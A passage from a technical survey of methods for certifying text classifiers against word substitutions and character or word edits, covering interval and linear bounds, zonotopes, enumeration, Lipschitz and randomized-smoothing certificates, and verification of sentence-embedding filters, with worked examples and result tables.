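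In the invented example, the substitutes are at most 2 away from "good" in each coordinate, so the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. If training moves "great" to (1, 0) and "fine" to (0, 1), as in the earlier example with the ball, the penalty falls to 2. The box becomes the square from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, and the interval certificate now succeeds because the lowest value of 1.5 − x + y there is 0.5.

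Shrinking the boxes alone is not enough, because multiplying every embedding by 0.1 would reduce every penalty by 90% and the next layer could undo the change. Pulling synonyms together can also bring unrelated words together through chains of synonyms. Wang and colleagues counter both effects with a second term that pushes randomly chosen words away from the original until they are a set distance apart. Setting this distance too small lowered accuracy on unaltered texts, while setting it too large enlarged the boxes and lowered certified accuracy.

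The table shows certified accuracy in percent for convolutional networks on three sentiment datasets. Interval training, which Jia and colleagues used, minimizes the worst-case error over the box.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training alone | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| New embeddings, ordinary training | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| New embeddings and interval training | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

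The middle row is remarkable because none of the layers after the embeddings were trained for robustness. However, Wang and colleagues stopped training the classifier after one pass through the data because further ordinary training reduced certified accuracy. Evidently, the later layers can learn to amplify even small differences between synonyms.

The combined method certified 84.78% of IMDB reviews when it measured the box by the sum of the distances, 81.47% when it used straight-line length, and 60.60% when it used only the largest coordinate. Penalizing only the largest coordinate lets the others stay wide, and each of them widens the intervals in the next layer.

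These figures are comparable only within the table. Wang and colleagues report 67.83% on IMDB for Jia and colleagues' method with its original convolutional network, while the original paper reports 74.2%, so the test texts, the substitution lists or the training probably differ. Wang and colleagues' attack results are also not an upper limit on the certified figures, because they ran the attack on a random sample of 1,000 texts. On Yelp, the combined method scored slightly less under attack (93.40%) than its certified accuracy, which would be impossible for a sound method if both were measured on the same texts.

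### Returning to the words at the last step

Intervals discard the word list as soon as the prover draws the box. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, keep more information by bounding the margin from below with a linear function of the input embeddings:

margin ≥ b + a₁ · u₁ + … + aₙ · uₙ

Here uᵢ is the embedding at position i, and the verifier computes b and the vectors aᵢ. In the last step, the verifier can minimize the right-hand side over the actual words instead of a box or a ball. For each position, it computes how much each allowed substitute would change aᵢ · uᵢ and keeps the change that lowers the right-hand side the most.

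Suppose the linear bound is 1.2 for the original text, and the worst substitutions at its three positions lower the bound by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. With a budget of one substitution, the attacker does best by changing the second position. The bound is then 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the text is certified. With a budget of two, the bound is 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the certificate fails, although the real margin may still be positive.

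Xu and colleagues compute the result with dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from solutions to smaller problems. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of the bound after the first i positions if the attacker has replaced j words. It is the smaller of two numbers:

- g(i − 1, j) plus the contribution of the original word at position i
- g(i − 1, j − 1) plus the lowest contribution of any substitute at position i

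The answer is the lowest g(n, j) over all j up to the budget. Since each position contributes separately, sorting the positions' worst changes and adding up the most harmful ones gives the same answer. The computation grows with the number of positions and the total length of the substitution lists, regardless of how many texts the lists can form.

Huang and colleagues' simplex gives a looser bound when the budget exceeds one. Its corners multiply a single change by the budget, so with a budget of two it allows the −0.9 change twice and gives 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, even though no text can replace the same word twice at once.

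Evaluating a linear lower bound only at the words does not remove hull loss if the bound must hold on the whole hull. For example, suppose the score is 0.5 at "good", "great" and "fine" but −0.5 at their average, (1, 1). Any valid linear lower bound is at most −0.5 at (1, 1). Because its value there is the average of its values at the three words, it must be −0.5 or lower for at least one of them, so no choice of slopes can certify this example.

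Xu and colleagues tested their method on SST-2 with a transformer and up to six substitutions. "Forward" bounds carry linear functions from the input towards the output, and "backward" bounds start at the output and replace each layer with functions of the previous layer. Methods with two names use the first for the inner layers and backward bounds for the output. The table gives certified accuracy in percent by substitution budget.

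| Training | Bounds | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 6 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | intervals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary | forward | 60.6 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary | forward and backward | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| For certification | intervals | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| For certification | intervals and backward | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

On the ordinary transformer, linear bounds certify 38.7% of the texts against six substitutions, while intervals certify almost none. So for at least 38% of the texts, intervals fail because of the proof method, not because a harmful substitution exists. The interval figures are the same at every substitution budget because the box always allows every word to change.

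The choice of bounds matters much less for the transformers trained for certification. Each figure in the last two rows is an average over five training runs, and the models in each row were trained with the same type of bound used to test them, so the 0.8-point difference includes the effect of training. These models classified about 78.5% of unaltered texts correctly, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary transformer.

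For an LSTM with ordinary training, none of the methods, including linear bounds, certified more than 0.6% of the texts, even with a budget of one. Training for certification raised this to about 76%, and the gain from backward bounds was then smaller than the variation between training runs.

### Transformers with every word changing

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, reduce propagation loss with DeepT, which represents possible values as zonotopes. A zonotope writes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For the square in the example, x = 1 + s and y = 1 + t. The score 0.5 + ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x) then becomes

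0.5 + (2 + s + t) − (1 + s) = 1.5 + t

The unknown s cancels, and the computed lower bound is the exact minimum, 0.5. Interval arithmetic gave −1.5 because it does not track that both terms depend on x. Real transformers also need approximations for softmax and products, so zonotopes reduce propagation loss without eliminating it.

Bonaert and colleagues report that their verifier, DeepT, certifies radii 28 times as large on average as those of the best earlier method. They also describe it as the first verifier to certify transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which every word may change. It certified a high share of these sequences, and checking every variant would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

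With a factor of this size, enumeration would still have been possible given enough time, which is not the case for a review with 10³¹ variants. DeepT saves that time but may return "unknown" where enumeration would give a definite answer. Someone with only a few important texts to certify could run DeepT first and then enumerate the variants of any text that remains unresolved.

### Substitutes with a different number of tokens

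Everything so far requires a substitute to take up as many vectors as the original word. Jia and colleagues meet this condition by giving each word one vector, but a model that splits words into tokens may not meet it. For example, if a tokenizer keeps "good" whole but splits "superb" into "super" and "b", "a good film" enters the model as three vectors and "a superb film" as four.

Like a ball, a hull or box keeps the number of vectors fixed, so it cannot contain both texts. The substitution also moves "film" from third to fourth place. Many transformers add position information to each vector, so the input vector for "film" changes even though the word does not.

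The simplest solution is to remove from the list every substitute whose token count differs from that of the original word. The proof stays valid, but the certificate no longer covers "superb", and a reader has to know the tokenizer to see why. A researcher who reports the original list but certifies only the shortened one would be overstating the result.

A prover can keep the full list of substitutes by making a separate region for each pattern of token counts. In the example, it encloses the one-token substitutes for "good" in one region and the two-token substitutes in another, and certifies both. The vectors within each region match up again because the token counts are the same. But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of positions. Ten positions that each allow one or two tokens have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and thirty have more than a billion. A substitution budget also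 reduces this number. If every original word is a single token and the attacker may replace at most two of the ten words, only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 patterns remain.

Recurrent networks offer another way to handle substitutions that change the text's length, because they read one token at a time and summarize what they have read in a state of fixed size. A verifier can compute the state after "good" and the state after "super" and "b", enclose both in a box, and continue from that box with "film". If one coordinate of the state is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the box spans the interval from 0.5 to 0.8 in that coordinate.

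Most published methods for transformers do not address edits other than word substitutions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that earlier transformer verifiers based on embedding balls cover only substitutions, not insertions, deletions or swaps. It names ARC as the only method that can verify arbitrary combinations of these changes, and ARC works only on recursive models such as LSTMs. The equivalence in the paper's title suggests a way to extend ARC to transformers, but only those with one layer. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* describes its method as suited to fixed-length substitutions and leaves changes of length to future work.

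For a deeper transformer, the practical choices are therefore to restrict the list, certify each token pattern separately, or use a method that runs the classifier on actual texts and so doesn't have to enclose them in one region.

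## Certifying by enumeration, string distance and random sampling

Running a classifier on a text shows how it labels that text. Certification methods that work on texts therefore don't have to enclose the allowed words in a region of embedding space, and a substitute can have any number of tokens. However, most threat models contain too many texts to run the classifier on every one.

### Running the classifier on every text

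Enumeration runs the classifier on every text in the threat model. The classifier is robust on that set if every label is correct, and any wrong label identifies a text that an attacker could submit. The result is exact because enumeration uses no relaxation or bound, so it never returns "unknown". It works for any architecture and tokenizer, without access to the weights.

Time is the limit. In the earlier example of 30 words with eight substitutes each, a classifier that labels 1,000 texts per second needs:

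| Substitution budget | Texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 28,081 | 28 seconds |
| 3 | 2,106,801 | 35 minutes |
| 4 | 114,357,681 | 32 hours |

It saves time to run an attack first and enumerate only the variants of texts that survive it.

Spelling changes can be enumerated in the same way. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 60, there are 11,800 ways to replace one character, 11,860 ways to insert one and at most 200 ways to delete one. The classifier takes 24 seconds to process all the resulting texts. Two edits allow roughly 280 million texts, which would take about three days.

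### Counting edits between strings

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. A ball in this distance contains only strings that someone could type, and a reader can tell whether a text is inside by counting edits, without a synonym list. But useful radii are small, because the ball also contains texts with a different correct label. For example, replacing one letter turns "this is not good" into "this is now good".

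Interval methods cannot handle a Levenshtein ball. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that if any character may replace any other, the box at each position must contain the whole alphabet, so together the boxes contain every text of the same length. Insertions and deletions also change the length, which a box cannot represent.

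Their method, LipsLev, bounds how much a single edit can change the margin. Let m(S) be the margin of text S and d the Levenshtein distance in characters. The method computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for all texts S and S′

|m(S) − m(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′)

If the margin is positive, it cannot fall below zero until the attacker has made m(S)/G edits. The certified radius is this number rounded down. For more than two classes, the method takes the smallest radius over all incorrect classes.

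G is a product with one factor for each stage of the network:

- For the embeddings, the factor is the largest norm of any character's embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. The norm limits the effect of an insertion or deletion, and the distance limits the effect of a replacement.
- For each convolutional layer, it is the sum of the norms of the layer's weight matrices.
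- For the output, it is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

Levenshtein distance applies only to symbols, so between layers the method uses the ERP distance, which compares sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

Suppose the embedding factor is 0.5, two layers have factors of 1.5 and 2, and the output factor is 0.8. Then G = 0.5 · 1.5 · 2 · 0.8 = 1.2. A text with a margin of 2.6 has a certified radius of 2, which is 2.6/1.2 ≈ 2.17 rounded down. The true effect of an edit may be much smaller than G, because G is calculated as if every stage amplified a change as much as it can. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reduce this overestimate by training networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

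LipsLev certifies 38.80% of AG-News texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two. It needs a single run per text, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it verifies texts 10,000 to 10 million times as fast as existing methods. The proof is deterministic and applies to the network itself, but the method covers only convolutional classifiers.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) counts edits to whole words and can certify any type of classifier. It deletes each word of the text independently with probability p, classifies what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. It then outputs the most frequent label.

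Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, the random step deletes all of them, and the remaining text is the same as if there had been no attack. The attack can therefore change each label's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. If the winner leads the runner-up by a share g, it still wins as long as g > 2(1 − pʳ), which gives

certified radius = the largest r for which pʳ > 1 − g/2

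The paper proves that the same formula holds when the attacker may also insert and delete words. With a lead of 0.9 and a deletion rate of 90%, the radius is 5, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 is above the threshold of 0.55 and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 is below it. A deletion rate of 80% gives a radius of only 2.

The lead cannot exceed 1, so pʳ must always be above 0.5. This puts a ceiling on the radius, however good the classifier is. The table sets that ceiling beside the results for RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer:

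| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without / with voting | Median radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% / 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% / 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% / 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% / 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% / 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

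On Spam-assassin and LUN, at least half of the texts already have the largest radius the deletion rate allows, so only a higher rate could raise their radii. Topic and spam labels can evidently still be predicted after most words are deleted. On SatNews, the classifier receives about 19 words of an average article for each prediction, and the vote is still right for 92% of the articles. Deletion does more harm on film reviews, presumably because a few words often carry the sentiment.

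These radii are not directly comparable with those of LipsLev, which count characters. A character edit within a word is one word replacement, but adding or removing a space can split a word or join two, which takes two word edits. A radius of two words therefore covers any single-character edit. The AG-News results still differ in the type of network and in whether the guarantee is probabilistic.

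### Voting over random substitutions

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, certifies a synonym table instead of an edit distance. It works in four steps:

1. Give each word a perturbation set, a list of words that the random step may put in its place.
2. Draw 5,000 random versions of the text, choosing each word with equal probability from the perturbation set at its position, and classify them all.
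3. Compute the winner's lead over the runner-up as a share of the votes.
4. Subtract one allowance for the attacker and another for sampling error. If the result is positive and the winner is the correct label, the text is certified.

The attacker's allowance depends on how much the perturbation sets of synonyms overlap. Suppose the text is "good film" and each perturbation set has 20 words. Among the sets for the allowed substitutes for "good", the one that overlaps least with the set for "good" shares 18 of its 20 words. For "film", the smallest overlap is 19 of 20.

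The original text has 20 · 20 = 400 equally likely random versions. If the attacker replaces both words, the altered text also has 400, and 342 of them (18 · 19) are also versions of the original. The classifier gives these shared versions the same label as before. Only the other 58, or 14.5%, can change the vote, so the correct label loses at most 0.145 of the vote and the runner-up gains at most 0.145. The attacker can therefore reduce the correct label's lead by at most 0.29.

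In general, let q₁, …, q_R be the smallest overlaps at the R positions where overlap is lowest, with R the substitution budget. The largest possible shift is

Q = 1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R

The 5,000 votes give only an estimate of the true vote shares. Ye and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its expected value. With n samples, k classes and a failure probability of δ, a text is certified if

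observed lead − 2Q − 2√((ln(1/δ) + ln k) / (2n)) > 0

For two classes, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.046. If "good film" gets 4,500 positive votes and 500 negative ones, the lead is 0.80. The text is certified because 0.80 − 0.29 − 0.046 = 0.464, which is above zero. With 3,300 votes against 1,700, the lead is 0.32, which exceeds the attacker's allowance of 0.29 but not the combined allowance of 0.336. Certification therefore fails, though it would succeed with enough additional samples if the lead stayed at 0.32.

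Long texts need almost complete overlap. If 200 positions each have an overlap of 0.99, the product is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so Q is 0.87 and no lead is large enough. SAFER avoids this by building perturbation sets from chains of synonyms. If a word belongs to a group of at most K connected words, its perturbation set is the whole group. All members then have the same set, so replacing one with another does not change the vote. In larger groups, the set consists of the K words most similar to the original, and the overlap may fall below 1.

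A larger K increases the overlap but puts less suitable words into the random versions. The table shows the effect for a convolutional network on IMDB, with every word open to attack:

| K | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000, the method certifies nearly every correct vote, but the vote is often wrong. Ye and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound is possible from the vote shares of the two leading labels alone, so a better certificate would need more information about the classifier.

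For the same type of network and threat model, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews and the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74%, a difference of about 18 of the 1,250 test reviews. The difference was larger on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where SAFER certified 24.92% and the interval method 14.00%. SAFER's main advantage is that it also works for large models. With BERT, it certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews.

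Ye and colleagues compare this last figure with the 20.1% that an ordinary BERT scored under the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and conclude that their model must score at least 87.35% under attack. That follows only if the attack takes its substitutes from the certified synonym table.

### Hiding words instead of listing synonyms

The certificate of Zeng and colleagues needs no synonym table. Their method, RanMASK, keeps k randomly chosen words of a text with h words and hides the rest behind a mask token. If the attacker has changed d words and the mask hides all of them, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The probability that at least one changed word stays visible is

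Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

No label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, whatever the new words are. A correct label with a share above 0.5 + Δ therefore keeps its majority. For a text of ten words with three visible and one changed, Δ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, so the correct label needs a share above 0.8.

Zeng and colleagues weaken this condition by multiplying Δ by β, the correct label's share of the vote among masked texts where a changed word is visible. The attacker can take votes from the correct label only in those texts, so this is valid if β is exact. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, and the paper replaces it with p, the label's overall share, on the grounds that the two are close on average when the changed positions are random. An attacker would instead choose the positions that matter most.

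This can produce a false certificate. Suppose a positive text of ten words contains "love", and the classifier sees three words at a time. It votes "positive" on all 36 masked texts that show "love" and on 54 of the 84 that do not, so p = 90/120 = 0.75. The approximate rule gives 0.75 − 0.75 · 0.3 = 0.525, which is above 0.5, so it certifies the text as robust to any change of one word. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that turns those 36 votes negative, the positive share falls to 54/120 = 0.45 and the label flips.

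Setting β to 1 always gives a valid proof. In the example, it gives 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, so certification correctly fails. When almost all votes agree, the two rules give nearly the same result.

The published radii also appear to be one word too large. The table compares the medians that Zeng and colleagues report for AG-News with the largest number of changed words that their condition could allow for a text of 38 words, about the average length, if every vote were correct:

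| Share of words hidden | Accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 10 |

With 40% of the words hidden, a changed word stays visible in 60% of the masked texts, so an attacker could control a majority of the votes by changing one word, and no certificate for even one word is possible. The paper's pseudocode explains the discrepancy, because it tests 0, 1, 2 and more changed words in turn and returns the first number that fails. The reported median of five words is therefore probably four. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, RanMASK had a median of two on the same dataset with 80% of the words hidden, which supports this reading.

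Masking and deleting words can be compared fairly in the same experiments, because both methods used RoBERTa and the same training procedure. At their best settings, the two methods had equal median radii on four of the five datasets, and on SatNews deletion reached 8 words and masking 7. At an equal radius, deletion gives the stronger guarantee because it also covers attacks that insert or delete words. The *CERT-ED* paper also reports that its deletion method is three times as fast. Masking was slightly more accurate on AG-News, the dataset with the shortest texts, at 93.91% against 93.33%.

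Certificates based on masking and deletion allow an attacker to use any new words, but only a few of them. Eight words are about 2% of an average SatNews article. SAFER's certificate allows changes at every position, but only to listed synonyms.

### Adding noise to embeddings

Some voting methods add random noise to the embeddings instead of changing words. The classifier then votes on vectors that don't correspond to any word, even though the guarantee is meant for texts. These methods also need a classifier that accepts vectors as input, so they cannot certify a model that is available only through a text interface.

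The usual noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the most frequent label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the vote stays the same for every shift of the joined embedding vector with straight-line length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For "good" in the invented example, with σ = 1, the score is 1.5 plus noise with a standard deviation of √2. This score is positive with probability 0.856, which corresponds to 1.06 standard deviations, so R = 1.06. For this linear score, the method gives the exact radius of the ball, but the ball still leaves out "great" and "fine".

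Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, a different team from the one behind SAFER, connect this radius to a synonym list. For each position i, they compute the distance rᵢ from the original word's embedding to its farthest listed synonym. If the attacker replaces every word with its farthest synonym, the joined vector moves by

R̂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

The text is certified if R̂ is at most R. As with balls and boxes, this works only for synonyms with the same number of tokens as the original word.

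Certifying a long text requires very strong noise. If 100 words each have a farthest synonym at distance 0.5, then R̂ = 5. Even if 5,000 votes all agree, a 99% confidence bound on p_A is only about 0.9991, which limits R to roughly 3.1σ, so the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 1.6 in each coordinate. Over the 768 coordinates of a BERT embedding, this moves each word's embedding by about 44, almost 90 times the distance to its farthest synonym. The method therefore depends on training the classifier to tolerate such noise.

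*UniT* compares its method with CISS, an earlier method that adds the noise at a later layer. CISS needs interval bounds to determine how far synonyms can move the vectors at that layer, while UniT takes the distances from the embedding table. With BERT and the same training loss, UniT's certified accuracy was 91.24% on Yelp, compared with 89.22% for CISS, and 84.32% on AG-News, compared with 82.93%.

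Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend smoothing in embedding space to four operations, with a suitable kind of noise for each:

| Operation | Random noise |
|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | staircase-shaped distribution, which makes close synonyms more likely |
| Reordering | uniform |
| Insertion | Gaussian |
| Deletion | keeps each embedding or sets it to zero |

To handle changes of length, Text-CRS pads or cuts every text to a fixed number of positions and describes each operation as a reordering of the vectors combined with a change to some of them. Inserting a word, for example, moves a padding vector into the gap and changes it into the new word's embedding. If every word's embedding is within 1.5 of the padding vector, r insertions change the joined vector by at most 1.5√r, so an R of 3 covers the embedding changes for four insertions. The certificate must also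 cover the reordering, and the proof must account for words pushed off the end when the text already fills all positions.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% in experiments that included five attacks. *CERT-ED* objects that, as statements about edit distance, the Text-CRS certificates guarantee nothing for texts of more than two words. A certified accuracy does not settle this unless it comes with the number of word insertions or deletions allowed for the text in question.

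Text-CRS in turn criticizes as impractical SAFER's assumption that all synonyms are equally likely. The assumption may make SAFER's votes less accurate, but the proof is still valid because the equal probabilities describe the defender's random step, and the attacker may pick any listed synonym.

### Certifying a shortened text

*CluCERT*, whose conference version appeared in 2026, applies voting to language models that users can access only through an interface. It first uses a language model to rate the importance of each word and keeps a fixed number of the highest-rated words. It then creates 1,000 random versions of this shortened text by replacing words with synonyms. It groups the versions by meaning, keeps only the largest group and uses the language model to classify each version in that group.

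The certified radius counts changes to the shortened text, so a radius of 2 covers replacing any two of the words that remain after the selection. A real attacker changes the submitted text before the language model selects words from it. Replacing one word could change the ratings of others, so the shortened versions of the original and altered texts could differ in many more than two words. A guarantee for the submitted text would require a proof that the selection is stable, which *CluCERT* does not give.

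Even for the shortened text, the argument has gaps:

- The proof assumes that if the random step replaces every word the attacker changed, the original and altered texts become identical. But the replacements are synonyms of the words they replace, so different words lead to different replacements. SAFER accounts for this through the overlap of its perturbation sets.
- The bound contains a factor γ, which should cover the worst case. *CluCERT* sets it to the correct label's share of the vote under an independence assumption, as Zeng and colleagues do with β, so the example with "love" applies here too.
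- The paper proves that grouping enlarges the radius if it raises the leading label's share and lowers the others. It does not prove how far an attacker can shift the vote after the grouping, which itself depends on the input.

With ChatGPT-3.5, the average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG-News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on texts shortened in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it was 1.16, compared with 0.80 for RanMASK. These figures may help compare the two methods, but they are estimates for shortened texts and do not certify the submitted ones. The method more clearly saves time, since producing 1,000 random versions took about a seventh as long as with SelfDenoise, an earlier method that asks a language model to fill in the masked words.

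### What sampling costs

The table lists the published settings. In the sampling methods, each run classifies one random version of the text.

| Method | Changes covered | Runs per text | Chance of certifying a non-robust text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | any finite set | one per member | none |
| LipsLev | a few character edits | 1 | none |
| CERT-ED | a few word edits | 5,000 | at most 5% |
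| SAFER | listed synonyms | 5,000 | at most 1% |
| RanMASK | any replacement of a few words | 6,000 | at most 5% if β is set to 1 |
| *CluCERT* | words of the shortened text | 1,000 | no proven limit |

The failure probability applies to each text separately, so if an operator tests 1,000 texts that are not robust, a limit of 5% allows 50 false certificates on average. In SAFER's formula, tightening the limit δ from 1% to 0.001% raises the allowance for sampling error only from 0.046 to 0.070. Halving that allowance takes four times as many samples.

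Enumeration is better than sampling when a threat model contains fewer than 5,000 texts, because it needs fewer runs than SAFER and gives an exact answer about the original classifier.

A voting certificate covers only the majority vote, not the individual predictions of the original classifier. In the example with "good film", 500 of the 5,000 random versions received negative votes. The attacker may be allowed to write some of those versions, and the original classifier gets them wrong even though the vote is certified. The vote and the original classifier can also differ in accuracy on unaltered text. *UniT* reports a certified accuracy of 89.04% on IMDB and an ordinary accuracy of 87.87%, which would be impossible for the same classifier on the same texts.

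An operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the voting classifier. At 1,000 runs per decision, a filter that checks a million comments a day needs a billion runs a day. Using fewer votes reduces computation, but the certificate applies to the result of an unlimited number of votes, and a small sample can produce a different winner.

Voting also makes attacks a less reliable test. Zeng and colleagues ran TextFooler, the attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, against RanMASK on AG-News. Accuracy under attack was 42.7% when the system averaged the classifier's scores and 55.1% when it counted votes. They attribute part of such gains to the attack's search method, which depends on measuring how each change affects the score. An attack designed for voting systems might find more errors.

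## Certifying regions of sentence-embedding space

Some classifiers use a sentence encoder, usually a pre-trained transformer, to turn a whole text into one vector, which a small network then labels. Every vector has the same length, so insertions, deletions and paraphrases don't cause the token-count problem that they cause for regions around single words. The small network is also easy to verify, but the proof applies only to that network, and it covers a text only if the encoder places the text inside the certified region.

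Casadio and colleagues examine this arrangement for filters that screen questions before they reach a chatbot. Their first dataset has 3,400 questions that should make a chatbot disclose that it is not human, such as "Are you a robot?", and 3,400 other sentences. The second has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones. They certify only regions around robot questions and medical queries, because missing a medical query may cause harm, whereas stopping a harmless question is a nuisance.

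The encoder is a version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters. The classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence and has one hidden layer of 128 units and two output scores. With ordinary training, its test accuracy was 93.57% for robot questions and 94.49% for medical queries. The researchers verified it with ERAN, an incomplete verifier, and Marabou, a complete one.

### The embedding gap and generalisability

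Most vectors in a sentence-embedding space do not come from any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, and they also use the term when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. A certified region may therefore contain no sentence except the one it was meant to protect, or it may contain sentences that should have a different label.

To measure how empty the regions are, the researchers generate variants of the sentences and count how many fall inside. If V is the set of the variants' vectors and S₁, …, Sₗ are the regions, then

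generalisability = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|

If 40 of 1,000 variants lie in at least one region, generalisability is 4%. A variant counts even if it falls in the region of a different sentence.

Simple rules produce most of the variants. Some rules insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat characters. Others delete, repeat or reorder words, change verb forms, or add a negation. For medical queries, a language model called Polyjuice also writes paraphrases. The first experiments use 144,500 variants of robot questions and 11,209 variants of medical queries.

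### Small and large cubes

The simplest region is a cube around each sentence's vector, a ball with p = ∞ and radius ε. The table gives percentages first for robot questions, then for medical queries. Its last row shows the results for a single box around the whole class. The researchers shrank this box until it contained no training sentence from the other class.

| Region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Variants inside |
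|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67 / 97.86 | not reported | 1.95 / 0.09 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00 / 5.00 | 1.79 / 37.96 | 38.47 / 28.49 |
| One box per class | 0.00 / 0.00 | not reported | 50.91 / 37.13 |

The small cubes are easy to verify but nearly empty, like many certified balls around single words. All 989 medical cubes together contain ten variants. The larger cubes contain far more, but few of them pass verification. (In their running text, Casadio and colleagues give 48% for the larger robot cubes, but their own count of 55,592 out of 144,500 is 38.47%.)

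Generalisability also counts variants in regions that failed verification, so it can overstate how many sentences the proofs cover. ERAN verified none of the larger robot cubes, for example, so its proofs cover none of the 38.47% of variants inside them.

Some trade-off is unavoidable, because a larger cube contains the smaller one around the same point. But Marabou proved 37.96% of the larger medical cubes and ERAN proved only 5%, so ERAN failed on at least about a third of them because of its approximations.

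A box that Marabou fails to verify does not always contain a misclassified vector. On one set of medical boxes, Marabou verified 82.24%, while αβ-CROWN, another complete verifier, verified 88.41%. If both tools are sound, Marabou must have stopped without an answer on about 6% of the boxes, probably because it ran out of time.

Other certification failures occur because the region contains a real counterexample. Casadio and colleagues contributed a benchmark called Safenlp to the annual verification competition. Its results in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) include both proofs and counterexamples, and Kaulen and colleagues report both for 2025 as well. The 2026 competition also used the benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026)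 that the rules now require a counterexample to lie inside the stated region, without any numerical tolerance. Otherwise, one tool could prove the original claim while another "disproved" it with a vector just outside the region.

### Boxes around variants

A cube extends equally far in every direction, whether or not sentences with the same meaning lie there. Casadio and colleagues therefore also draw a box around each sentence and several of its variants. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", six word-level changes give variants such as "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?" and "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?". Before drawing the boxes, the researchers rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the boxes smaller.

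For robot questions, these word-level boxes contained 47.67% of the variants, and Marabou verified 11.69% of the boxes. Both figures are higher than those for the cubes with ε = 0.05, which have about the same volume.

For medical queries, boxes around Polyjuice paraphrases contained 28.74% of the variants, and Marabou verified 61.57% of the boxes. Their better shape made them substantially easier to verify than the larger cubes, but they contained only 28 more of the 11,209 variants, even though their average volume was 200 times that of the cubes.

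The difference in volume is less dramatic than it seems, because in 30 dimensions, making every side 19% longer multiplies the volume by about 200.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) credits Casadio and colleagues as the first to argue for using such boxes systematically in both training and verification. It also describes boxes that are not tied to a particular input, so a specification can cover a general range of inputs.

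### Results after adversarial training

To make more regions verifiable, the researchers trained the classifier on difficult vectors from inside them. As in the method of Miyato and colleagues, the algorithm moves vectors in the direction that increases the classifier's error, but it puts any vector that leaves its region back inside. For boxes, the size of the move in each coordinate depends on the box's width in that coordinate.

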